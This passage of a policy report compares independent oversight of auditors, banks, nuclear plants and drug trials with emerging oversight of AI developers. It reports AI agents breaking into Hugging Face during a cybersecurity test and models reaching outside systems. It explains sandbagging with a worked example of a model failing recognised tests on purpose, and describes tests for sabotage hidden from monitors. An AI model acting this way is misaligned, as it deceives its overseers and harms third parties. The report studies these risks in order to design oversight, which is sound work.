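These results conflict, and an argument for independent auditors that counts both better and worse finances as evidence is somewhat suspect. Part of the difference may come from the comparison groups. Barone and colleagues included towns in self-governing regions that had not adopted the lottery, while Vannutelli excluded those regions because they set their own budget rules. Her comparison seems safer. Neither study involved repeat checks or accuracy bonuses, so the Italian evidence comes closer than Gujarat's to testing random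 selection alone.

South Korea's results are weaker. Under a system in place since 2019, companies there choose their auditor for six years, and the regulator names one for the next three. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, associate the system with better accounts. Under an older rule, regulators also picked auditors for certain companies, and researchers disagree about whether that helped. *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?* found less inflation of profits at those companies, while Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, found no improvement on any of four measures.

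The newer effect appeared in the year before the regulator's auditor arrived, when a common measure of how much managers adjust their profits fell from 0.016 to zero, as Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reports. Companies say this proves that a change of auditor is enough, whoever makes the choice. They may be right, because an auditor who knows that another auditor will soon review the same books has a good reason to be careful.

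The reform was also expensive. Research for the Korean regulator found that fees and hours had risen but did not clearly confirm that audits had improved, according to Asia Business Daily. The regulator, the Financial Services Commission, said in *FSC Plans to Improve Accounting Rules to Enhance Transparency and Stability* (2023) that experts generally saw more transparency, while businesses doubted it was worth the cost.

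### How far the results carry beyond pollution

The conflict of interest probably extends to other kinds of review, and may be worse there. Carbon Market Watch's *Carbon market auditing process inherently flawed, concludes new paper* (2025) describes research on the auditors of carbon credits, who must judge, for example, whether a forest would have survived without the project. That question has no measurable answer, and neither does whether a nuclear plant has a healthy safety culture, which leaves a reviewer more room to favour the client without consciously lying.

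The remedy is harder to transfer. Two honest experts may disagree about a safety culture, so it would be unfair to dock one expert's pay for differing from the other. Random assignment also needs a pool of roughly interchangeable reviewers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the experiment's first year. There are far fewer qualified people in the nuclear industry and far fewer specialists in some rare diseases, and many of them know each other.

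Vannutelli adds in a later version of her abstract that the Italian lottery worked better when the auditor had more expertise, which suggests a trade-off between avoiding bias and keeping knowledge. Duflo and colleagues thought auditors of complicated firms might need assignments longer than a year, because learning a client's business takes time.

### Advice backed by someone else's power

Little Harbor, Wells Fargo's reviewers and the torcetrapib monitoring board could only advise. Their influence depended on a regulator that could withhold something the firm wanted, whether a restart, permission to grow or approval to sell a drug.

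Influence that rests on a regulator's threat depends on the regulator's willingness to act. Exclusion from federal health programs, the threat behind an independent review organization, is the harshest penalty but one of the least credible against a large drug maker. The Fed's cap on Wells Fargo's growth was milder, and the Fed could keep it for seven years partly because existing customers lost little. Influence also weakens once the company has what it wants from the regulator. Davis-Besse's outside assessors started work after the NRC had let the plant restart.

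Some overseers have direct authority. *Out of Site, Out of Mind?*, a study of corporate monitors by Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023), describes a 2005 agreement between prosecutors and the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb that let a monitor require the company to take any step he thought necessary for compliance. He reported quarterly to the Justice Department, and senior managers could read his reports only after the department had. The chief executive lost his job after the monitor uncovered antitrust violations unrelated to the original case.

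### Raw results and prepared reports

The sponsor's managers cannot choose which deaths a drug trial's monitoring board hears about, an advantage few other reviewers have. The offsite board at Davis-Besse and the risk committee at Silicon Valley Bank relied much more on what staff chose to tell them.

Evidence is easy to review in clinical trials because everyone agrees beforehand on what to count, and the whole result may fit on a page. A bank or a nuclear plant produces an enormous number of records, and a part-time committee that received all of them would learn very little. Such a committee lacks its own analyst, who could rerun a bank's interest-rate model under the old assumptions or go and look at a reactor head. Little Harbor did something similar by interviewing hundreds of workers itself.

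Even so, good data did not guarantee a good decision, as the Vioxx trial showed.

### Permanent committees and temporary overseers

Standing bodies tend to fail by getting used to problems, as Davis-Besse's safety engineers and Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee did. An imposed overseer starts without those habits but serves only for a limited time.

Gallo and colleagues studied 193 agreements from 2001 to 2019 in which the Justice Department deferred or dropped the prosecution of a listed company in return for reforms. Fifty-nine of them required a monitor, whom the company paid. Companies with monitors committed 18% to 25% fewer violations (roughly 8 to 12 fewer) than the other companies while the monitor was on site. After the monitor left, violations returned to their earlier level.

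Prosecutors did not assign monitors at random, but the result is still worth taking seriously because companies with and without monitors had similar records before the agreements. The difference also persisted when the researchers matched companies with similar agreements and governance. Whether a company got a monitor depended partly on chance, since some administrations favored monitors much more than others did. Regulators might have been more lenient with companies that already had a monitor, making violations seem to fall, but the researchers found no drop in environmental inspections.

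Monitors who stayed longer, or had done the job before, left more lasting changes in a company's ethics and compliance norms. But the researchers inferred those norms from what executives said on calls with investors, and executives can learn to talk about ethics without changing much else. Monitors were also costly, at about 2% of net income, and the companies they watched later produced fewer patented inventions.

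Companies have long complained about the cost and scope of monitors. GAO's *Corporate Crime* (2009) found that prosecutors had followed their guidance in selecting monitors, but that the Justice Department could better explain its role in resolving conflicts. *Crime and Punishment*, a study of corporate prosecutions, says there is little empirical evidence on how prosecutors' settlements affect companies' later behaviour.

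If the finding is right, setting a fixed date for the overseer to leave, as most drug companies' agreements do, is a weakness because the company can wait until then. The Millstone order avoided this, but the NRC still had to guess whether the improvement would last without an overseer.

### Why the record favours failures

Regulators send monitors to badly run companies, which makes the monitors look less effective than they are. Suppose some companies would each commit 50 violations without a monitor and 40 with one, while better-run companies without monitors each commit 30. The monitored companies would break the law a third more often than the others, even though monitors had cut their violations by a fifth. This may partly explain the long list of drug makers with repeat agreements.

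Critics also choose which cases to study. *Third-Party Auditing Cannot Guarantee Carbon Offset Credibility*, a paper published by the University of Pennsylvania's law school, examined 95 carbon projects that had received too many credits. Drilled, a climate news outlet, reports that 21 of the 33 auditors approved by Verra, the largest carbon registry, had worked on at least one of these projects. Verra objected in *Beyond the Headlines* that the researchers had picked known failures out of 2,485 registered projects. That objection is fair if readers treat the 95 projects as a failure rate, but it doesn't explain why so many different auditors approved them.

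Successful prevention is even harder to study, especially when accidents are rare. If 100 reactors each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident every year, and good review boards halved that chance, the expected number of accidents over 20 years would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. There would probably be no accident in either case, so nobody could tell from the record whether the boards had helped. Comparing the seven arrangements also cannot isolate the effect of any one feature, because they differ in several ways at once and come from different industries and decades.

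Duflo and colleagues counted false readings, which were common, instead of waiting for people to fall ill. They also cite a theoretical scheme in which a supervisor changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. The quality manager in Braithwaite's interviews was already doing much the same thing by slipping weak samples into his own laboratory's work. A utility could test its review board by planting a harmless error in the papers for the next meeting.

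## Comparable arrangements at AI developers

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a committee of directors that can hold back a new model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has outside evaluators working in its offices. Both companies and four others have told the White House that they will hire external auditors by the end of 2026. The evaluators' placement and the auditing commitments date from autumn 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work.

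### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee most closely resembles a bank's board risk committee. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. He left the committee that September, when the company made it independent under Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Managers brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and it can delay a release until the company has dealt with its concerns.

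The Fed's rule gives a bank's risk committee no power to block individual business decisions, whereas OpenAI's committee can block one of the company's most important ones.

The committee's powers also have some legal backing. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised as a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change, on certain conditions. The committee stayed with the nonprofit and could require safety measures, up to halting a release. Its chair could attend the for-profit company's board meetings but not serve as a director. On safety and security questions, the company's directors had to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

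That last condition addresses a problem that American banking law left alone: directors owe duties to shareholders who may profit from risks to other people. But at the time of the reorganisation, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board. Any product his committee halted would therefore have belonged to a company that its other members helped to direct. The boards of Silicon Valley Bank and its parent had a similar overlap.

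OpenAI had an obvious occasion to use the committee in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Jain explained why the company held the model back but not who made the decision, so it is unclear whether the committee was involved. Managers may have acted alone, or they may have expected the committee to refuse the release and decided not to ask. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI will delay a model over safety, but it does not show that the committee can force a delay.

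### METR's staff at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the company. He wanted them to check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and the finished models. He compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

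A team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started work by mid-October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace and have access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic's reasoning is similar to the case for monitoring boards in clinical trials. The company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, but it can let a few outsiders see the material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

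Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). METR may tell readers whether Anthropic has done this and whether the findings depended heavily on the removed material.

METR had to use that right within three weeks. On 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR share its broadest conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard even to describe without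 revealing confidential information.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, since publishing instructions for speeding up AI research could increase the risks METR was assessing. But much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to interpret it. Other experts cannot check METR's interpretation without the evidence. METR was not working for a regulator, whereas at Millstone the NRC received Little Harbor's reports at the same time as the company and could judge them for itself.

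### Is METR independent enough?

The newsletter essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published a month before Anthropic announced the details, concludes that it is not. The essay quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. METR has about 35 staff, not all of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands.

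METR does not accept payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Developers give it access and tokens, the units of text in which they sell use of their models. In an essay, Gyges argues that these tokens are worth millions of dollars and traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme that the grant-maker Coefficient Giving funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The essay adds that Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic.

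The financial objections are the weaker part of this case. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, so free use for that purpose is hardly income, although free tokens for METR's other research would be more like a subsidy. The grant reached METR indirectly, and Gyges admits having no proof that anyone intended this. In every arrangement compared in the previous section, the firm under review paid the reviewer, so METR's refusal of fees is an improvement.

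The social ties matter more, though they are hard to avoid in a small field. The Palisades board has the same difficulty. Six people also cannot follow everything that thousands of employees do, so they will have to choose carefully what to look at.

Anthropic's ability to expel METR is probably the most important objection, though Gyges treats it as the least. A bank cannot remove its government examiners, and they do not need to stay on good terms with the bank to keep their jobs. If expelled, METR could still test Anthropic's released models from the outside, much as it has assessed models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without that company's involvement. But it could no longer examine unreleased models or see how Anthropic uses them.

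Expelling METR would embarrass Anthropic, which has publicly presented the arrangement as a way to hold itself accountable. METR has also shown some willingness to displease Anthropic. It opened its November report by telling readers how much of the best evidence was missing.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Outside testing at OpenAI began with individual models. The company has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, released in 2023. For GPT-5, outside groups examined whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive people, undermine oversight, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. These tests can reveal a dangerous ability, but they are less likely to show whether the company properly monitors its own use of AI.

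In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

An assessor working to an agreed scope has less freedom than METR, which has employee-like access at Anthropic, and could miss the worst problem if it lies in an area nobody thought to include. Delay could matter more than redaction if a critical report appeared only after millions of people were using the model. However, OpenAI's arrangement does not depend on a single organisation, and four groups with different methods are less likely to share a blind spot.

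Because METR works with both companies, it can compare them. It had already tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, then a public one after the developers had approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR assessed whole companies and did not wait for a product launch, so it could cover models the public had never used.

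### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

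1. Controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company fixes problems.

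The design is conventional and would be familiar to a bank's risk managers. Three of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing, and the accord specifically calls for controls against this.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

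The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the companies must have standards to audit against. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitment on directors is even looser, since each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so he could replace the members of any committee that displeased him.

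The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that hired a lenient auditor, or none, would face bad publicity but no penalty under the accord.

### AI Assurance Levels

An "audit" can be anything from a week of reading documents to years of inspection. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish them. The levels describe how confident an outsider can be in an audit's conclusions, not how safe the company is, so a careful audit could reach a high level and find that the company was dangerous.

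At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and must take much of what the company tells them on trust. The higher levels require deeper access and more checking. At the fourth, verification is continuous and thorough enough to detect a company trying to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level as a baseline for developers of advanced AI, and the second as a near-term goal for those at the forefront.

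A developer might tell its auditor that it has trained no model more powerful than the one under review. To check this claim, a first-level auditor might interview staff and read the company's records. A fourth-level auditor would also need a reliable way to account for the company's computing power, because a large secret training run would use a lot of it.

METR's team is at Anthropic continuously, but that alone would not put it at the top of the scale, because six people relying on the company's systems could miss something the company had deliberately hidden. The accord does not require any particular level, so an auditor hired in December could satisfy it with much less work than METR has already done.

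### Advice without a licence behind it

The six questions used for the older industries show where these arrangements are strong and weak.

| | OpenAI's committee | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | The nonprofit's board | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each company |
| Who pays? | OpenAI | METR's funders; Anthropic provides workspace and access | METR takes no fee; the others' terms are unclear | Each company |
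| What may they see? | Managers' briefings and safety test results | Internal tools and much non-public information | Whatever the agreed scope covers | Not specified |
| What may they order? | A delay or halt to a release | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| To whom do they report? | The nonprofit's board | Anthropic and the public, after redactions | OpenAI and the public, after redactions | A committee of the company's board |
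| What happens when managers overrule them? | The company could break its agreement with two states | METR can publish its criticism | They can publish, perhaps after a delay | The board committee is meant to step in |

No AI developer's oversight body is backed by a regulator with licensing power. Little Harbor had no authority to give orders at Millstone, but the reactors could not restart without the NRC's approval. If METR reported that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, no rule would stop the company from releasing its next model. OpenAI's committee comes closest because its powers are part of an agreement with two attorneys general, but those officials do not license AI models.

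No AI developer has an outside reviewer that someone else chose for it, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did during the experiment. None has given an outside evaluator a fixed term that the company cannot cut short.

### The bills in Congress

Three bills would give the government a much larger role, though none had become law by early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The bills differ on who would test the models.

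Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one House Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test a model before the company released it or used it internally. Testing before internal use is important because a developer may use a powerful model for its own research long before selling it. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improved and require people to keep a set degree of control over the work.

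These evaluators would resemble resident bank examiners much more than METR's staff do, since a company could not choose or remove them. But because they would be part of the regulator, a company might tell them less than it tells evaluators it has invited, much as one drug company in Braithwaite's study withheld information from the FDA.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which suggests that developers already need to keep the government satisfied. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent verification organisations for testing, and how well the testing worked would depend heavily on whether developers could choose and pay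 the organisations that tested them.

Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of the new rules would not apply until the middle of 2028.

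## Which features would transfer to AI developers

AI developers could copy some features of the older arrangements without waiting for Congress. For example, reviewers can test a model directly, which is easier than inspecting a reactor. Other features worked only because a regulator could keep a plant shut or stop a bank from growing, so copying them would require a new law or a binding agreement.

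### Limits set before the results arrive

Clinical trials can fix their stopping limits in advance because everyone agrees on what to count, usually deaths or serious illness. AI developers have no such obvious measure. The worst harms they worry about have not happened, so testers have to measure what a model can do and then judge how dangerous that is.

Brundage and colleagues note that developers' safety policies often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and make vague claims about safeguards. A usable limit would specify the test, the score that counts as too high, and what the company must do next. Auditors could register the plan before testing, as many scientists do, so that nobody can switch to a more favorable measure after seeing the results.

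The company should also need the oversight body's consent to change a limit. Silicon Valley Bank loosened its interest-rate model after breaking its limit, and an AI developer that was late with a release would be tempted to do something similar.

### Raw data that managers cannot filter

An independent statistician prepares the figures for a drug trial's monitoring board, so the company's managers cannot filter them. AI developers could fairly easily give a board unfiltered evidence too, because reviewers can question a model thousands of times themselves and the company's computers can log what the model does.

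Reviewers must be sure that they are testing the model the company uses. Developers can change a product's behaviour without training a new model, for example by altering how several copies of the existing model work together, and outsiders may learn of the change only afterwards. An oversight body would need permission to test any version at any time, including unreleased ones, and a way to confirm which version is running. It would also need its own analysts, because a part-time committee cannot read millions of logs.

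### A regulator's veto over the reviewer

The NRC's veto over the choice of overseer at Millstone worked because its staff knew enough to question the candidates, and because the reactors could not restart without an approved overseer. No American law requires an AI developer to get a licence, so a developer would face few consequences if a regulator rejected its reviewer.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, which would have moved the veto to an earlier stage. A Commerce Department official would license verification organisations, and the largest developers would have to hire one. A developer could still choose the most lenient licensed organisation, unless the official assigned one by lot.

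Until a law passes, a developer could give the veto to someone it does not control, such as a state attorney general. The attorneys general of Delaware and California already have an agreement with OpenAI, although neither office specialises in AI.

### A safety officer with a line to the board

A bank's chief risk officer can bypass the chief executive and go directly to the directors. This works only if the officer can safely annoy the chief executive and the directors want to listen.

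Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, found that neither condition was secure at OpenAI. One team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided what to pass on to the company's leaders and directors. The chief executive appointed the group after consulting the board, and its members had no protection from removal. The directors therefore depended on the chief executive's appointees for the information they needed to challenge him.

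Caputo would require the board to approve these appointments, protect the members from removal, and pay for their work from a fund that does not depend on the company's growth. These rules could slow decisions. They could also make a poor safety officer harder to dismiss, but this is manageable if the board can still remove the officer for stated reasons.

Many developers also lacked a committee for such an officer to report to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found board-level risk oversight at only three of 12 developers. The White House accord calls for such committees, so the number may rise in 2027. But directors may struggle to use even the powers they have. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, and most of the board was replaced.

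### Conditions on restarting or growing

Millstone's owner had to improve before it could restart its reactors, and Wells Fargo had to improve before it could grow past its asset cap. For an AI developer, the equivalent incentive might be permission to release a model or to train a larger one.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defined a catastrophe as a single incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Each order would state the conditions for lifting it. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

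At Millstone, the company had to show that it had improved, whereas under this bill the government would have to make its case again every three months. The bill's approach suits an emergency but would be a weak remedy for a poor safety culture, which can take years to change.

A growth limit also has to apply to something measurable, as the Fed's limit on Wells Fargo applied to the bank's assets. The nearest equivalent for AI is the computing power used in training, but developers keep learning to build better models with the same amount, so a fixed cap would weaken over time. Closing Millstone removed the danger from that plant, but holding back one developer's model does little good if another company releases an equally dangerous one a month later.

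### Protection for staff who report problems

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months earlier.

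Millstone's workers could take concerns to Little Harbor, and a panel reviewed serious punishments before they were imposed. AI staff are just as likely to spot a problem early, but they have no equivalent of Little Harbor. An engineer with unvested company shares also has a lot to lose by reporting a problem.

Developers could fix much of this themselves. They could let any employee speak privately to the oversight body, exempt those conversations from confidentiality agreements, and ask the body to review the dismissal of anyone who had recently raised a concern. Brundage and colleagues also mention rewards for whistleblowers. The oversight body should also compare the number of concerns it receives with the number managers receive.

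### Fixed terms and public reports

Little Harbor could criticise Millstone in public because the company needed its approval and could not dismiss it at will. METR has no such protection at Anthropic. A developer could give its reviewers a three-year contract, pay any costs in advance, and agree to end the contract early only for misconduct or a security breach.

The reviewer should serve a fixed term, but the oversight should not have an end date, because the improvement Gallo and colleagues found under corporate monitors disappeared once the monitors left. Reports should also come out on dates the company cannot move, since a warning is much less useful after a release.

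### An invented release-monitoring board

Larkspur, a hypothetical AI developer, sets up a board modelled on those that oversee clinical trials. Its five members are two AI safety researchers, a computer security specialist, a statistician and a former hospital manager who knows how a cyberattack affects a hospital. They serve for four years, own no shares in Larkspur, and receive their fees from a fund that the company pays into in advance.

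In a hypothetical example, the AI developer Larkspur and its oversight board agree on a charter before anyone tests the next model. The charter sets numerical limits on two dangerous abilities. A real board would have to debate each numerical limit.

| | Breaking into computer networks | Hiding sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 200 simulated company networks | 400 programming tasks in which testers tell the model to plant a harmless flaw |
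| What counts as a success for the model | It takes control of the network without human help | Larkspur's monitoring software misses the flaw |
| Success rate that the charter treats as too dangerous | 15% | 5% |
| Score that stops the release | 22 or more | 13 or more |

Fifteen per cent of 200 is 30, but the charter stops the release at 22 because a dangerous model might score low by luck. A model that could break into 15% of all such networks has only about a 4% chance of scoring 21 or less. A model that can hide 5% of its sabotage has a similar chance of scoring 12 or less on the other test. Larkspur therefore has to show that its model is safe enough, whereas a trial's board usually needs evidence of harm before it stops a drug.

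An outside team runs the tests and prepares the results. It keeps the test networks secret so that Larkspur cannot train the model on them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at, keep or train on such material, and suggest adding marked data that would later show whether a model had learned from it. Larkspur may see the scores because its engineers need to know what went wrong to fix it, whereas a drug company has to stay blind to interim results.

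The model breaks into 26 networks and hides five flaws, so it crosses the first limit but not the second. The charter sets out what happens next:

1. The outside team tells the board and Larkspur's chief executive on the same day.
2. The release stops automatically, and only engineers working on safeguards may use the model inside the company.
3. The board meets within three days. Larkspur can point out errors in the test, and then the board deliberates alone.
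4. If the result stands, Larkspur adds safeguards and may ask for one retest on 200 new networks.
5. If the model passes, the board recommends release. If it fails, Larkspur must change the model substantially before the board will test it again.
6. Larkspur's directors can overrule the board only in writing, and must publish the fact at once.

In the retest the model breaks into 14 networks, and the board recommends releasing it. If Larkspur could retest as often as it liked, a model with a true success rate of 15% would have about a one-in-three chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Monitoring boards face the same problem when they check a trial's results repeatedly.

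The third step allows for mistakes like the incomplete count of deaths in the CAST heart drug trial. Patients in that trial kept taking the drugs while the board waited for better figures, but Larkspur's release stays on hold while its board checks.

### Where the comparison with drug trials breaks down

Once Larkspur releases its model, there is no control group. If cyberattacks on hospitals rise by 20% the next month, the cause could be Larkspur's model, a rival's model or a new criminal gang. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three kinds of information available after a release: how customers build the model into their products, how people use those products, and reports of incidents and harm. It also describes ways to put identifiable patterns into a model's output. These could help investigators link the model to a particular attack, but the board still would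 not know how many attacks would have happened without the model.

Larkspur could release the model to a randomly chosen tenth of its customers first and compare them with the rest. The comparison might reveal suspicious use, but the victims of a cyberattack may not be customers, so the board still could not compare the harm in the two groups.

Another difference from drug trials is that an AI model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose Larkspur's model could break into 20% of networks but recognised 60% of the tests and failed those on purpose. It would succeed in about 16 of the 80 tests it did not recognise, and would pass the safety assessment. More tests of the same kind would not help. The outside team would need tests that looked like ordinary work, and would have to check the model's written reasoning and internal workings for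 signs of holding back. The charter could treat such signs as failing the assessment, whatever the score.

The biggest difference is that an AI model can do harm before its release. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that about 700 agents had joined it, all during an evaluation. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) warns that companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods to speed up research, with wide permissions and less and less human oversight. A board that met only before a public release would miss this. Larkspur's board would have to test the model on isolated computers before the model got access to the company's own systems, and test it again before release.

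### The case for bank-style supervision

Some people would prefer to put government supervisors in charge of this work, as happens at big banks. Permanent teams would get to know one company well and could demand any document or return to a subject at any time. A company can prepare for a yearly inspection or learn to fill in a standard form, but it is harder to prepare for an examiner who may ask about anything. In 2014 the Fed had 15 to 20 staff for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Only a handful of American companies build the most advanced models, so similar teams for AI would be affordable.

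Silicon Valley Bank is a counterexample, because its supervisors watched it break its interest-rate limits for three years and did little. Supervisors who work with one company every day may also start to share its outlook or hope for a job there. Agencies can reduce that risk by rotating staff at least every five years, making them wait before joining a company they supervised, and examining the same subject at several companies at once.

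Political pressure is harder to prevent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House's influence has reached the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department. The center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Each of the three bills in Congress would put its new regulator in the same department.

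Government supervisors could compel answers and examine several developers at once, which no company board can do. Their existence would still be a poor reason to abolish a company's own oversight body, which could keep working if a new administration told the supervisors to reduce their scrutiny.

### Who hires the referee

A rival proposal relies on government-licensed private verification organisations. Its supporters argue that agencies understand AI less well than developers do and cannot update their rules fast enough. Connecticut has enacted a pilot in which the state may approve up to five such organisations, but a similar bill failed in California.

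AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under most of these plans developers would choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the model, points out that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work was poor.

The threat of losing certification is not enough to keep auditors honest. Gujarat's auditors could lose their certificates, and many still reported what their clients wanted. Revocation would also come too late if the first evidence of poor work was a catastrophe.

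The verifiers could still be useful if someone else assigned them. A regulator could pay them from a levy on developers and ask a second team to repeat part of each assessment. Brundage and colleagues suggest both as possibilities, but they endorse no particular way of paying auditors and say there is little evidence on the alternatives.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act contained one strong safeguard. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. That resembles Braithwaite's duty to tell the regulator, but it would apply only to the most extreme findings, and a verifier that wanted to keep its client might avoid making one.

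### Could insurers do the job?

AI Frontiers proposes instead that developers be required to buy liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudged the danger would lose its own money. The Institute for Law & AI compares this with fire insurance. Fireproofing a house also protects the neighbours, so a company that insures the whole street gains more from it than any single owner does. An insurer that covered several AI developers might likewise pay for safety research that helped them all. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. This liability would give developers more reason to buy insurance.

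The insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents, according to Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that insurers cannot see whether their customers' safeguards exist, and that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature. These insurers are mainly worried about businesses that use AI, but they would also need a way to check safeguards before they could insure AI developers.

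A disaster could also cost far more than any insurer can pay. Suppose a safeguard would cut the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The safeguard would save society an average of $250 million a year. An insurer whose policy paid out at most $5 billion would save only $2.5 million a year, so it would have no financial reason to demand a safeguard that cost more than that. Kierans and colleagues describe a similar gap in nuclear power, where American law caps a plant's liability at the insurance available, even though an accident could cause more damage than that.

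Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government programme that would charge developers a fee for each large training run. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Both could help with losses that ordinary insurers will not cover. But Trout would base the fee on computing power, and if that were the only factor, careful and careless developers would pay the same. Someone would have to inspect developers to set a fairer price. Insurers would therefore still need independent reviewers, though they might be a good source of funding for them, at least for moderate risks.

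### Scarce experts and trade secrets

Any form of oversight needs qualified people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff assessing the safety of advanced AI. Many of the organisations are small, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that they could easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess. Many other experts own shares in AI developers.

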